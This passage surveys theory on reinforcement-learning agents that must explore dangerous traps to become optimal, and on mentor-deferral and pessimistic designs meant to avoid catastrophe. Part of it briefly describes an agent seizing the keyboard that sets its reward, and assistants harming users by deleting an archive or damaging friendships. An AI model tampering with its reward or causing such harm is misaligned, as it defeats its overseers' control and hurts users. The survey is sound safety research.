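Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that even this forgiving standard is dangerous. Their theorem's only condition on the true world is what they call the No Heaven assumption, that no course of action has a value approaching 1, which would mean near-maximal reward permanently. The agent may still receive the maximum reward occasionally.

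For example, a robot works beside a lake that freezes every winter. It crosses the ice three times, gains nothing, and never crosses again. A second world is identical except that the fourth crossing brings maximal reward forever. This world is computable, because a program can count crossings. The robot observes the same things in both worlds, so it behaves the same in both. But in the second world, a value of 1 is available every winter, and the robot's value stays below that by a margin that doesn't shrink, so the robot is not asymptotically optimal there.

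The same argument works after any number of crossings, so a strongly optimal robot must cross infinitely often. Cohen and colleagues call this the "Try Everything" lemma. It covers any course of action a program can specify, starting from any situation that keeps recurring and that a program can recognise.

If every crossing has at least a 1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving $n$ crossings is at most $0.99^n$, which tends to zero. The theorem generalises this to any event. An event is accessible if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed course of action would cause the event with at least a fixed probability $\varepsilon > 0$. If the agent is strongly optimal, every event either happens or eventually stops being accessible, with probability 1. For weakly optimal agents, the result covers only situations that make up a lasting share of all time steps.

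Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated when its own destruction is no longer accessible to it. They reason that an advanced agent with no remaining way to destroy itself must have lost much of its ability to act. But destruction can also become inaccessible while the robot works as well as ever. Suppose people keep making the robot's surroundings safer, so that the risk of the $n$th crossing falls to $1\%/n^2$ and other dangers shrink in the same way. The risk of destruction then eventually drops below any fixed $\varepsilon$, so destruction counts as inaccessible.

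### Posterior sampling and curiosity

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), by Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, studies posterior sampling without episodes, where the agent acts on each sampled world for a while before drawing another. It proves that the expected gap between the agent's value and the best achievable value tends to zero.

One of their examples shows why the agent keeps experimenting. A detour may become worthwhile after step 10, after step 1,000, after any other step, or never. Before step 1,000, no observation can count against the world in which the detour is worthwhile from then on, so that world's posterior probability never falls below its prior. The agent therefore repeatedly draws worlds of this kind and takes the detour each time. A failure rules out only the worlds in which the detour should already have been worthwhile. Leike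 and colleagues warn that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap because it might contain hidden treasure.

They also showed that posterior sampling isn't strongly optimal, and left open whether it is weakly optimal. Cohen and colleagues list it as weakly optimal. They add that it satisfies the Try Everything lemma in any case, even in a world with an accessible heaven.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced the first agent with a proof of strong optimality. The agent, called Inq for "inquisitive", seeks information directly. It considers exploratory expeditions of every length, and takes the next step of an expedition with a probability proportional to how much the whole expedition is expected to change its beliefs, up to a cap that is lower for longer expeditions. Inq's initial uncertainty is finite,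 so it has only a finite amount to learn, and its probability of exploring tends to zero.

That decline doesn't protect Inq, because Inq can still explore infinitely often. Unlike information-directed sampling, Inq gives weight to information about anything, so learning that a pit is deep counts as much as learning where the reward is.

An agent that maximises expected reward can stop exploring. The best-known example is AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent that considers every computable world and gives simpler ones a higher prior probability. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the behaviour with a smaller agent, whose familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that this step never comes. Trying the second action at the start has an expected value of 0.59, so it is better than never exploring. If the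 agent tries again at step 100 and gets 0, the chance that the action will ever give 1 is only about 1%. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries it again.

AIXI is therefore not asymptotically optimal, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions added exploration, such as Thompson sampling, as a remedy. In a world with traps, the added exploration again risks a permanent mistake. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring. But when it stops depends on its prior, and Leike and colleagues point out that a bad enough prior can keep such an agent following almost any poor policy that yields some reward.

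### How other guarantees avoid the problem

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a trap as a state that, once entered, makes regret grow in proportion to time. An agent that enters a trap at the start and loses one unit of reward per step loses a million units over a million steps, whereas regret that grows with the square root of time would be on the order of a thousand. If the environment may contain arbitrary traps, no algorithm can guarantee that regret will grow more slowly than time, so most theorems exclude traps in some way.

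Many assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Leike and colleagues use a related condition, recoverability:

$$\sup_\pi \Big|\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*}\big[V^*(h_{<t})\big] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\big[V^*(h_{<t})\big]\Big| \to 0.$$

An environment is recoverable if an agent that followed the worst possible policy until step $t$ can still achieve almost as much value from then on as one that acted optimally from the start, with the difference tending to zero as $t$ grows. Suppose repairing the worst mistake takes 50 steps. If the agent cares equally about the next 1,000 steps, the mistake lowers its value by at most 5%, and if it cares equally about the next 100,000, by at most 0.05%. Recovery therefore becomes easier if the agent looks further ahead over time. An agent with ordinary exponential discounting always looks equally far ahead, so the environment would have to allow ever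 faster repairs. Leike and colleagues prove that posterior sampling's regret per step tends to zero if the environment is recoverable and the discounting is suitable.

Other theorems, including the regret bounds for posterior sampling in simulated rivers and chains, assume that somebody resets the agent after each episode. A third group measures the agent's performance only from the state it has reached, either through asymptotic optimality or by calculating each episode's regret from the state that earlier episodes left it in. Kosoy notes that in sufficiently general environments, algorithms with low regret by such standards eventually enter every trap they encounter.

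These assumptions also matter in practice. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested learning methods as mistakes became harder to reverse. Every method designed to work without resets or to respect safety constraints ended up in the irreversible trap more often, while agents with resets kept learning. Methods that learn to return to a starting state did well after small deviations, but past a certain point no available action could bring them back.

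### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem concerns infinite time, and destruction can take extremely long to occur. Suppose an agent explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, and each exploratory action carries a 1% risk of destruction. It explores infinitely often, so it is certain to be destroyed eventually. But after a million steps it would have explored only about 14 times on average, and its chance of having survived is 87%. That chance doesn't fall to half until roughly step $10^{30}$. This schedule explores too rarely to learn every computable environment, but it shows that destruction may be certain in the limit and still be unlikely within a realistic lifetime.

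No real machine meets the theorem's premise exactly either. Lattimore and Hutter proved that a computable deterministic policy can't even be weakly optimal in every computable world. If a program can compute what the agent will do, another program can simulate a world that rewards only the opposite. Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that a simple modification extends this result to randomised policies. The theorem therefore describes an ideal that designers might try to approximate.

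Approximations can fail quickly, though. Cohen and colleagues tested simplified versions of Inq, posterior sampling and another information-seeking agent on a 10 × 10 grid, where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. All three kept exploring until they fell into traps. An agent that let a mentor explore for it did better. An agent that enters ten unknown cells on this grid has only an 11% chance of hitting no traps, so the result is weak evidence about environments where traps are rare.

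The most important premise for design is that the agent rules out no computable world. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would make him fly. He never tried it, and it bothered him that he could never settle the question. An agent with the full guarantee would have to jump, because it gives some probability to worlds in which jumping is rewarding. The lemma depends on an imagined heaven behind each dangerous action, so an agent whose prior knowledge excludes those heavens no longer has to explore there. Kosoy adds that this knowledge already exists for any task a person can do, so the hard part is transferring it to the algorithm.

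Wrong prior knowledge can be worse than none. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tested agents on a two-armed bandit in which the arm with the higher reward could be a trap. Ordinary Bayesian agents whose prior wrongly implied that the world was mostly safe kept pulling the trapped arm. Thompson sampling reduced their regret only slightly. An agent that also planned for the worst case over several probability models avoided much of this loss, but had substantially higher regret when the world was fairly safe.

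Partial knowledge may be enough if the agent can recognise what is familiar. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) lets an agent do nothing whenever an irreparable mistake is possible. The agent can learn when to act if its inputs all come from one fixed distribution. But if every input is far from anything familiar, it has no safe way to learn when acting would help.

### When the permanent harm falls on other people

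The theorem covers any event, so it also applies to permanent harm to a person. An email assistant that was certain to become optimal in every computable world would eventually delete the person's archive, unless deletion stopped being accessible to it. The assistant would keep running after this harm, as it would not after its own destruction, and could do the same to somebody else.

An assistant can use its knowledge of physics to rule out flying by jumping, but not to rule out strange wishes. It is easy to write a program that simulates a person who will be delighted forever once their archive has been deleted four times. If the assistant has to become optimal for every computable set of wishes, it has to allow for that person.

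The theorem assumes that the agent observes its reward, which is often false when the reward is somebody's wellbeing. Suppose an automatic reply damages a friendship in 1% of cases, but the user notices the connection and reports it in only a tenth of those. After 1,000 replies, the assistant has damaged about ten friendships, and there is a 37% chance that nobody has reported any of them. If it treats silence as success, it will conclude that sending replies is very safe. Plaut and colleagues make the related point that an agent never observes the true probability of a catastrophe, only whether one has occurred.

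An agent can learn about wishes without acting on them. The assistant can ask whether the person wants the archive without putting any friendship or letter at risk. But asking isn't enough to guarantee that the agent becomes optimal in every computable world. In some computable world the person is wrong about what they would enjoy, and the agent would still have to try the deletion to become optimal there. A designer who wants the person's answer to settle the matter has to give up the guarantee and let the system leave some possibilities untested.

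## Agents that ask a mentor instead of experimenting

An email assistant that is unsure whether to delete somebody's archive can hand the decision to a mentor and learn from what the mentor does, instead of deleting the archive to find out. A mentor is a person or trusted program that chooses the action on the assistant's behalf, such as the user or, in a company, an experienced secretary.

These designs give up the goal of behaving optimally in every computable world. Most are meant to do about as well as the mentor in the long run while asking less and less often. A guarantee is useful only if it covers both performance and how often the agent asks, since an agent could match the mentor by always asking or save the mentor's time by never asking.

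### Mentee lets somebody else explore

Cohen and colleagues proved that agents guaranteed to become optimal end up destroyed or incapacitated, and in the same paper they proposed an alternative called Mentee. Mentee has one posterior over possible worlds and another over the policies its mentor might be following. It maximises expected reward when it acts for itself and leaves all exploration to its mentor.

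For every number of steps $m$, Mentee calculates how much it expects to learn about the world and the mentor if the mentor takes over for $m$ steps. Its probability of deferring at step $t$ is

$$p_t = \sum_{m}\;\sum_{k=0}^{\min(m-1,\,t)} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\,\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{\eta}{m}\,V_{m,k}\Big\},$$

where $V_{m,k}$ is the expected information as it stood $k$ steps ago and $\eta$ sets how readily Mentee asks. The sum over $k$ keeps the probability up for a while after a promising moment, so the mentor has a chance to complete an excursion of $m$ steps.

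Mentee, like Cohen and colleagues' earlier agent Inq, has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability that it defers to the mentor tends to zero. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the value of Mentee's policy is eventually at least as high as the mentor's. They assume that the true world and the mentor's actual policy are among the candidates the agent considers, and that the agent looks only a limited distance ahead.

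Mentee did better than Inq and the other agents on the grid with permanent traps. Its mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. The reward dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward 75% of the time. Over 20 simulations, Mentee got more reward on average than its mentor and deferred to it on 6.7% of steps. However, a mentor that moves at random is easy to beat, and Mentee's candidate policies included the kind this mentor followed.

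Mentee is safe only when it explores. When it acts for itself, it chooses the plan with the highest average value under its posterior, so it may carry out a disastrous plan if that average is too high. The performance guarantee doesn't rule this out because, like asymptotic optimality, it covers only how well the agent does from whatever situation it has reached.

### One decision by a pessimistic agent

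Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, make the agent cautious when it acts for itself as well. Their agent ranks its world-models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a share $\beta$. If $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set it keeps and $V_\nu^\pi$ is the long-run value of policy $\pi$ in world $\nu$, it follows

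$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi.$$

Suppose the email assistant has three world-models, and values lie between 0 and 1:

| World-model | Posterior | Value of drafting replies | Value of sending them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondents like automatic replies | 70% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| They put up with them | 27% | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| One reply ruins the user's career | 3% | 0.50 | 0 |

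With $\beta = 0.95$, the assistant keeps the first two models, which together have 97% of the probability. Sending has the better worst case, 0.70 against 0.55, so the assistant sends. With $\beta = 0.99$, it must also keep the third model. The worst cases are then 0 for sending and 0.50 for drafting, so it drafts. An agent that maximised expected reward would send, because the expected reward is 0.82 for sending and 0.58 for drafting. As with the guardrail for the exploding bandit, looking for the worst case helps only if the agent has kept the model that contains it.

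To decide whether to ask, the agent uses posterior sampling. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor, and calculates the value $X$ of letting that mentor act in that world. It compares this with $Y$, the worst-case value of its own best plan, and defers if

$$X > Y + Z,$$

where $Z$ is random positive noise, for example a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 2.

Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that the mentor would send replies or draft them. With $\beta = 0.99$, $Y$ is 0.50. If the assistant draws the first world and a mentor who sends replies, $X$ is 0.90, so it defers if the noise is below 0.40, which happens 20% of the time. Over all possible draws, it defers about 10% of the time. With $\beta = 0.95$, $Y$ rises to 0.70 and the overall rate of deferring falls to 3.5%. If every available plan had a worst case of zero, the assistant would always defer.

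An agent using ordinary posterior sampling would send the replies if it drew an unrealistically optimistic world. Here, the draw only determines whether the mentor takes over, so a bad one wastes some of the mentor's time.

### Never being the first to cause something

Like Mentee, this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and its probability of asking tends to zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove that if an event hasn't happened yet, such as the deletion of the archive, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never make it happen for the first time through an action the agent chose itself. The designer doesn't have to describe the event to the agent or even think of it.

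The proof imagines a copy of the true world, $\mu_E$, which is identical until $E$ happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Before $E$ happens, no observation can distinguish the two, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at its initial value, $c_E$. As long as $\mu_E$ remains in the set of models that the agent keeps, any action that causes $E$ has a worst case of zero. The agent then either prefers another action or defers. Cohen and Hutter show that the probability of this protection lasting for the agent's whole lifetime is at least

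$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)},$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior probability of the true world. The proof requires the agent's models to include $\mu_E$. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world that a program can simulate within certain limits on time and memory, and considering events that a program can detect within similar limits.

If the true world starts with a probability of 1% and $c_E$ is 0.001, a 95% guarantee requires $\beta$ to be at least 99.99995%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make all the decisions for a while first, which should raise the probability of the true world. If that probability reaches 50%, the minimum $\beta$ falls to 99.9975%.

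The theorem covers good and bad events alike, so pessimism also discourages the agent from being the first to do something wonderful. The theorem stops applying to an event once that event has happened. If the mentor deletes a folder of duplicates, the theorem no longer covers deleting a folder, but it still covers deleting the archive. Guarding against narrower events generally takes more pessimism, because they need longer descriptions and a prior that favours simple worlds gives them a smaller $c_E$.

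The theorem also covers only the action that completes the event. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, but heads gives a reward of 1 and tails a half. However pessimistic the agent is, it learns to choose heads more than half the time, and an observer eventually becomes 99% certain that the choices aren't coming from a fair coin. Since a very pessimistic agent probably doesn't complete this event itself, the mentor must usually make the final choice. Similarly, an assistant could create a situation in which a mentor's routine decision causes the damage.

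Cohen and Hutter argue informally, without claiming to settle the matter, that pessimism also discourages tampering with the reward. An agent might have one world-model in which the reward is whatever number somebody enters at a keyboard, and another in which it is how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from taking over the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models values the takeover at no more than it is worth under the second model, which is presumably very little.

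*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty suggests that optimising is risky. Its optimising policy doesn't trigger any given simple event before a mentor has. Its regret relative to its best mentor provably grows more slowly than time, whereas Cohen and Hutter's performance results hold only in the limit. A version that a computer could run remains future work.

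### Delegating what the advisor might never do

Kosoy obtained explicit rates for a simpler problem, in which there are finitely many states and the agent knows the reward of each one. The agent also has a finite list of $N$ hypotheses, each specifying how the world works and how the mentor (Kosoy's "advisor") behaves.

The algorithm is a variant of posterior sampling. At the start of each interval, the agent draws a hypothesis and begins to follow the best plan for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would ever take that action in the current state. If the advisor never would under even one remaining hypothesis, the agent delegates to the advisor. The agent discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold, because otherwise it would have to delegate whenever the slightest doubt remained about an action.

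For example, suppose two hypotheses remain, each with a probability of 50%. Under the first, archiving newsletters is the best action and the advisor does it one time in ten. Under the second, it is a trap and the advisor never does it. When the agent draws the first hypothesis, it delegates. If the advisor archives the newsletters even once, that refutes the second hypothesis, and the agent can archive them itself from then on. If the advisor keeps declining, the probability of the first hypothesis falls below 1% after 44 delegations.

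The advisor has to be what Kosoy calls "sane". It must never take an action that destroys long-run value, and in every state it must have at least a small probability of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. A sane advisor can still be bad at the task, so always delegating could lead to large regret. In a bandit without traps, for example, even an advisor that acts at random is sane.

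An agent with a discount factor of $\gamma$ looks roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. Kosoy proves that regret grows as the 3/4 power of this horizon and the number of delegations as the 1/4 power. Ignoring constants, a horizon of 100 million steps gives about 100 delegations and a regret of about a million. The number of delegations is limited because each one gives the agent at least a certain amount of information about which hypothesis is true, and the initial uncertainty is at most $\ln N$.

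The constants are large, though. With 100 hypotheses, ten actions and an advisor who acts optimally 10% of the time, the worst-case bound on regret exceeds the largest possible regret until the horizon passes about 90 trillion steps, even if the bound's one unspecified constant equals 1. The result matters mainly because it compares the agent with the best possible policy in a world with traps, and shows that a little help is enough to avoid them.

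### Why occasional questions can fail

The designs so far all need a posterior over world-models, but the agent in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor. It never sees a reward, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe in all $T$ rounds, minus the agent's.

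The first result is that if the number of questions grows more slowly than $T$, there are problems in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This is true even if similar situations carry similar risks and the agent knows in advance which situations will arise.

In the proof, each situation is a point between 0 and 1, and the range is divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other is slightly risky in the middle and harmless at the edges. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help predict it in the next. Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, and the wrong action's risk of causing catastrophe is at most 1 in 20,000 and averages 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the others, so it takes the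 wrong action in about 450,000 rounds. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 1 in 77,000.

Each of these mistakes is almost harmless, and the agent gets no signal that it is making them.

### Asking in unfamiliar situations

This example depends on a mentor whose policy follows no learnable pattern. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. This means that either the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, or it has a finite VC dimension and the situations aren't too concentrated on particular points. Both dimensions measure how many arbitrary patterns of choices the class can produce.

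The other main assumption is local generalization. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe with action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then for any two situations $s$ and $s'$

$$\big|\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\big| \;\le\; L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert.$$

Taking the mentor's action from a similar situation is therefore almost as safe as taking the right action. The agent doesn't need to know $L$, but it must be able to measure how similar two situations are.

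The algorithm has a standard learner that predicts what the mentor would do. The agent then looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor, when asked, took the predicted action. If that situation is close enough, the agent takes the action, and otherwise it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random so that the learner keeps improving. The learner limits the number of wrong actions, and the similarity test limits the harm from each. For example, 200 wrong actions that each add at most 0.00005 to the risk add at most 0.01 in total.

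In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extended this to tasks with many steps, where an action can permanently change what is possible later. They compared the agent's total reward with that of a mentor who starts in the same state and makes every decision. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's measure, this one counts falling into a trap against the agent.

If a situation has $n$ dimensions, regret and questions both grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. This is slower than time, but for large $n$ only barely:

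| Dimensions | Share of the first million steps spent asking | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | $10^{8}$ |
| 3 | 18% | $10^{16}$ |
| 10 | 53% | $10^{44}$ |

A realistic description of an email would have far more than ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues reply that the agent starts with no data, so it has to cover the whole space of situations with questions. A record of past decisions could considerably reduce the number of questions. They also point out that an earlier bound by Ortner and Ryabko, for worlds in which every mistake is reversible, has the same exponent. So permanent mistakes don't seem to be the reason for the slow rate.

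The agent never uses rewards, so the guarantee holds for every reward function that the mentor's policy and the assumptions allow. This is useful when the reward is somebody's wellbeing, because a considerate mentor can steer the agent away from harm that nobody would have reported.

### Different rules for acting and asking

The table compares the four designs on the same points.

| Design | How it acts | When it asks | What is proved | Main assumptions |
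|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee (Cohen and colleagues) | Highest expected reward | More often when it expects to learn more | At least the mentor's level in the limit, with ever rarer questions | True world and mentor's policy among the candidates |
| Pessimistic agent (Cohen and Hutter) | Best worst case among the probable worlds | When a sampled mentor in a sampled world beats its own worst case by enough | As for Mentee, and it is probably never the first to cause a given event | As for Mentee, and real rewards stay above some positive minimum |
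| Delegative agent (Kosoy) | Best plan for a sampled hypothesis | When the advisor might never take the planned action | Regret against the best policy and delegations both grow more slowly than the horizon | Finitely many states and hypotheses, and a sane advisor |
| Familiarity test (Plaut and colleagues) | Prediction of the mentor's action | When no similar situation supports that action | Regret against the mentor and questions both grow more slowly than time | Learnable mentor, local generalization and exact distances |

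The first three agents combine rules that earlier sections treated as alternatives. Mentee maximises expected reward when it acts and seeks information when it asks. Cohen and Hutter's agent is pessimistic about its own plans but uses posterior sampling to decide whether the mentor might do better. Kosoy's agent roughly reverses this, using posterior sampling to produce a plan and a pessimistic check over all the remaining hypotheses to decide whether it may carry the plan out. Plaut and colleagues' agent has no posterior, though its similarity test is also a form of caution.

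These combinations work because the agent can learn by asking a mentor instead of experimenting. Experimenting is dangerous, while asking a safe mentor mostly takes up the mentor's time.

### Models that are too large or wrong

Cohen and Hutter's agent considers so many models of the world that no computer could calculate its posterior. They acknowledge that they have no tractable algorithm for a powerful agent, and hope that their results will hold for good approximations to Bayesian reasoning. This gap is serious because an approximation may drop the improbable models on which the theorem depends.

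A smaller set of models makes the calculation possible but may leave out the true world, in which case Kosoy's proof does not apply. If something happens that all the hypotheses rule out, the algorithm has to divide by zero, and Kosoy allows it to behave arbitrarily from that point. Cohen and Hutter include every world that a program can simulate. This makes it a mild assumption that the set contains the true world, but it brings back the problem of computing the posterior. It also gives the true world a tiny prior probability, so $\beta$ has to be even closer to 1.

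Plaut and colleagues replace the posterior with a measure of similarity. They say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use either, partly because it assumes a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) shows how an agent can fail to detect in time that it needs help. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the far right wall. They then moved the coin and let the agent ask an expert for help whenever it was unsure which action to take. Over 1,000 test levels for each method, asking always improved the results. But the agent rarely asked when it reached the coin, and mostly asked at the wall, after it had passed the coin. It could still benefit from the advice in the game, but the advice would have come too late if passing the coin had been a permanent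 mistake.

### Mentors who make mistakes or get tired

All these guarantees depend on the mentor. If the mentor is likely to cause a catastrophe, an agent that is just as likely to cause one has no regret. Plaut and colleagues say that a high-stakes system should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to build the system.

A single mistake by the mentor can have lasting effects. Kosoy's agent assumes that the advisor never enters a trap, so if a tired advisor does something dangerous once and no harm follows, the agent will consider that action safe in that state from then on. For Cohen and Hutter's agent, the mistake creates a precedent. Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor follows one fixed policy, which excludes a mentor who answers differently when tired.

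Mistakes become likely if the mentor makes many decisions. If each decision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous error, the chance of at least one in 5,000 decisions is 39%. The guarantee that questions become rare only partly solves this problem, because the total number of questions can grow without limit even as the probability of asking tends to zero. If that probability falls as $1/\sqrt{t}$, the mentor makes about 2,000 decisions in the first million steps and 63,000 in the first billion. Plaut notes that a capable mentor may be too expensive or impractical at scale, so his later work lets the agent do nothing instead.

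Cohen and Hutter argue against relying on the mentor only to veto dangerous actions, although this would take less effort if the mentor could recognise them. A person may fail to see that a complicated series of actions leads to disaster, but is very unlikely to carry out the same series by accident. The mentor therefore needs less understanding to choose an action than to judge the agent's choice. This advantage is smaller when the mentor has to take over partway through something the agent started. For example, a secretary who takes over a hostile email exchange may not know how to end it, even if they would never have started it.

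### Doing better than the mentor

An agent that just copied its mentor might also reach the mentor's level and cause few surprises. Cohen and Hutter accept that the case for their more complicated agent depends on it doing better, which they prove only for simple cases such as the coin. Kosoy's guarantee goes beyond the mentor's level because it compares the agent with the best policy, but it requires an advisor who, in every state, sometimes takes the best action. If the advisor never takes the best action in some state, the agent may be unable to tell that action from a trap.

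Cohen and Hutter argue informally that, in complex worlds, a 99% pessimistic agent should be able to use any pattern in its observations that is at least 99% certain to be real. People overlook such patterns all the time, so the agent should often outperform them. This is plausible at 99%. But in the archive example, the safety theorem required pessimism of at least 99.9975%, and at that level the agent can rely on far fewer of the patterns its mentor has missed.
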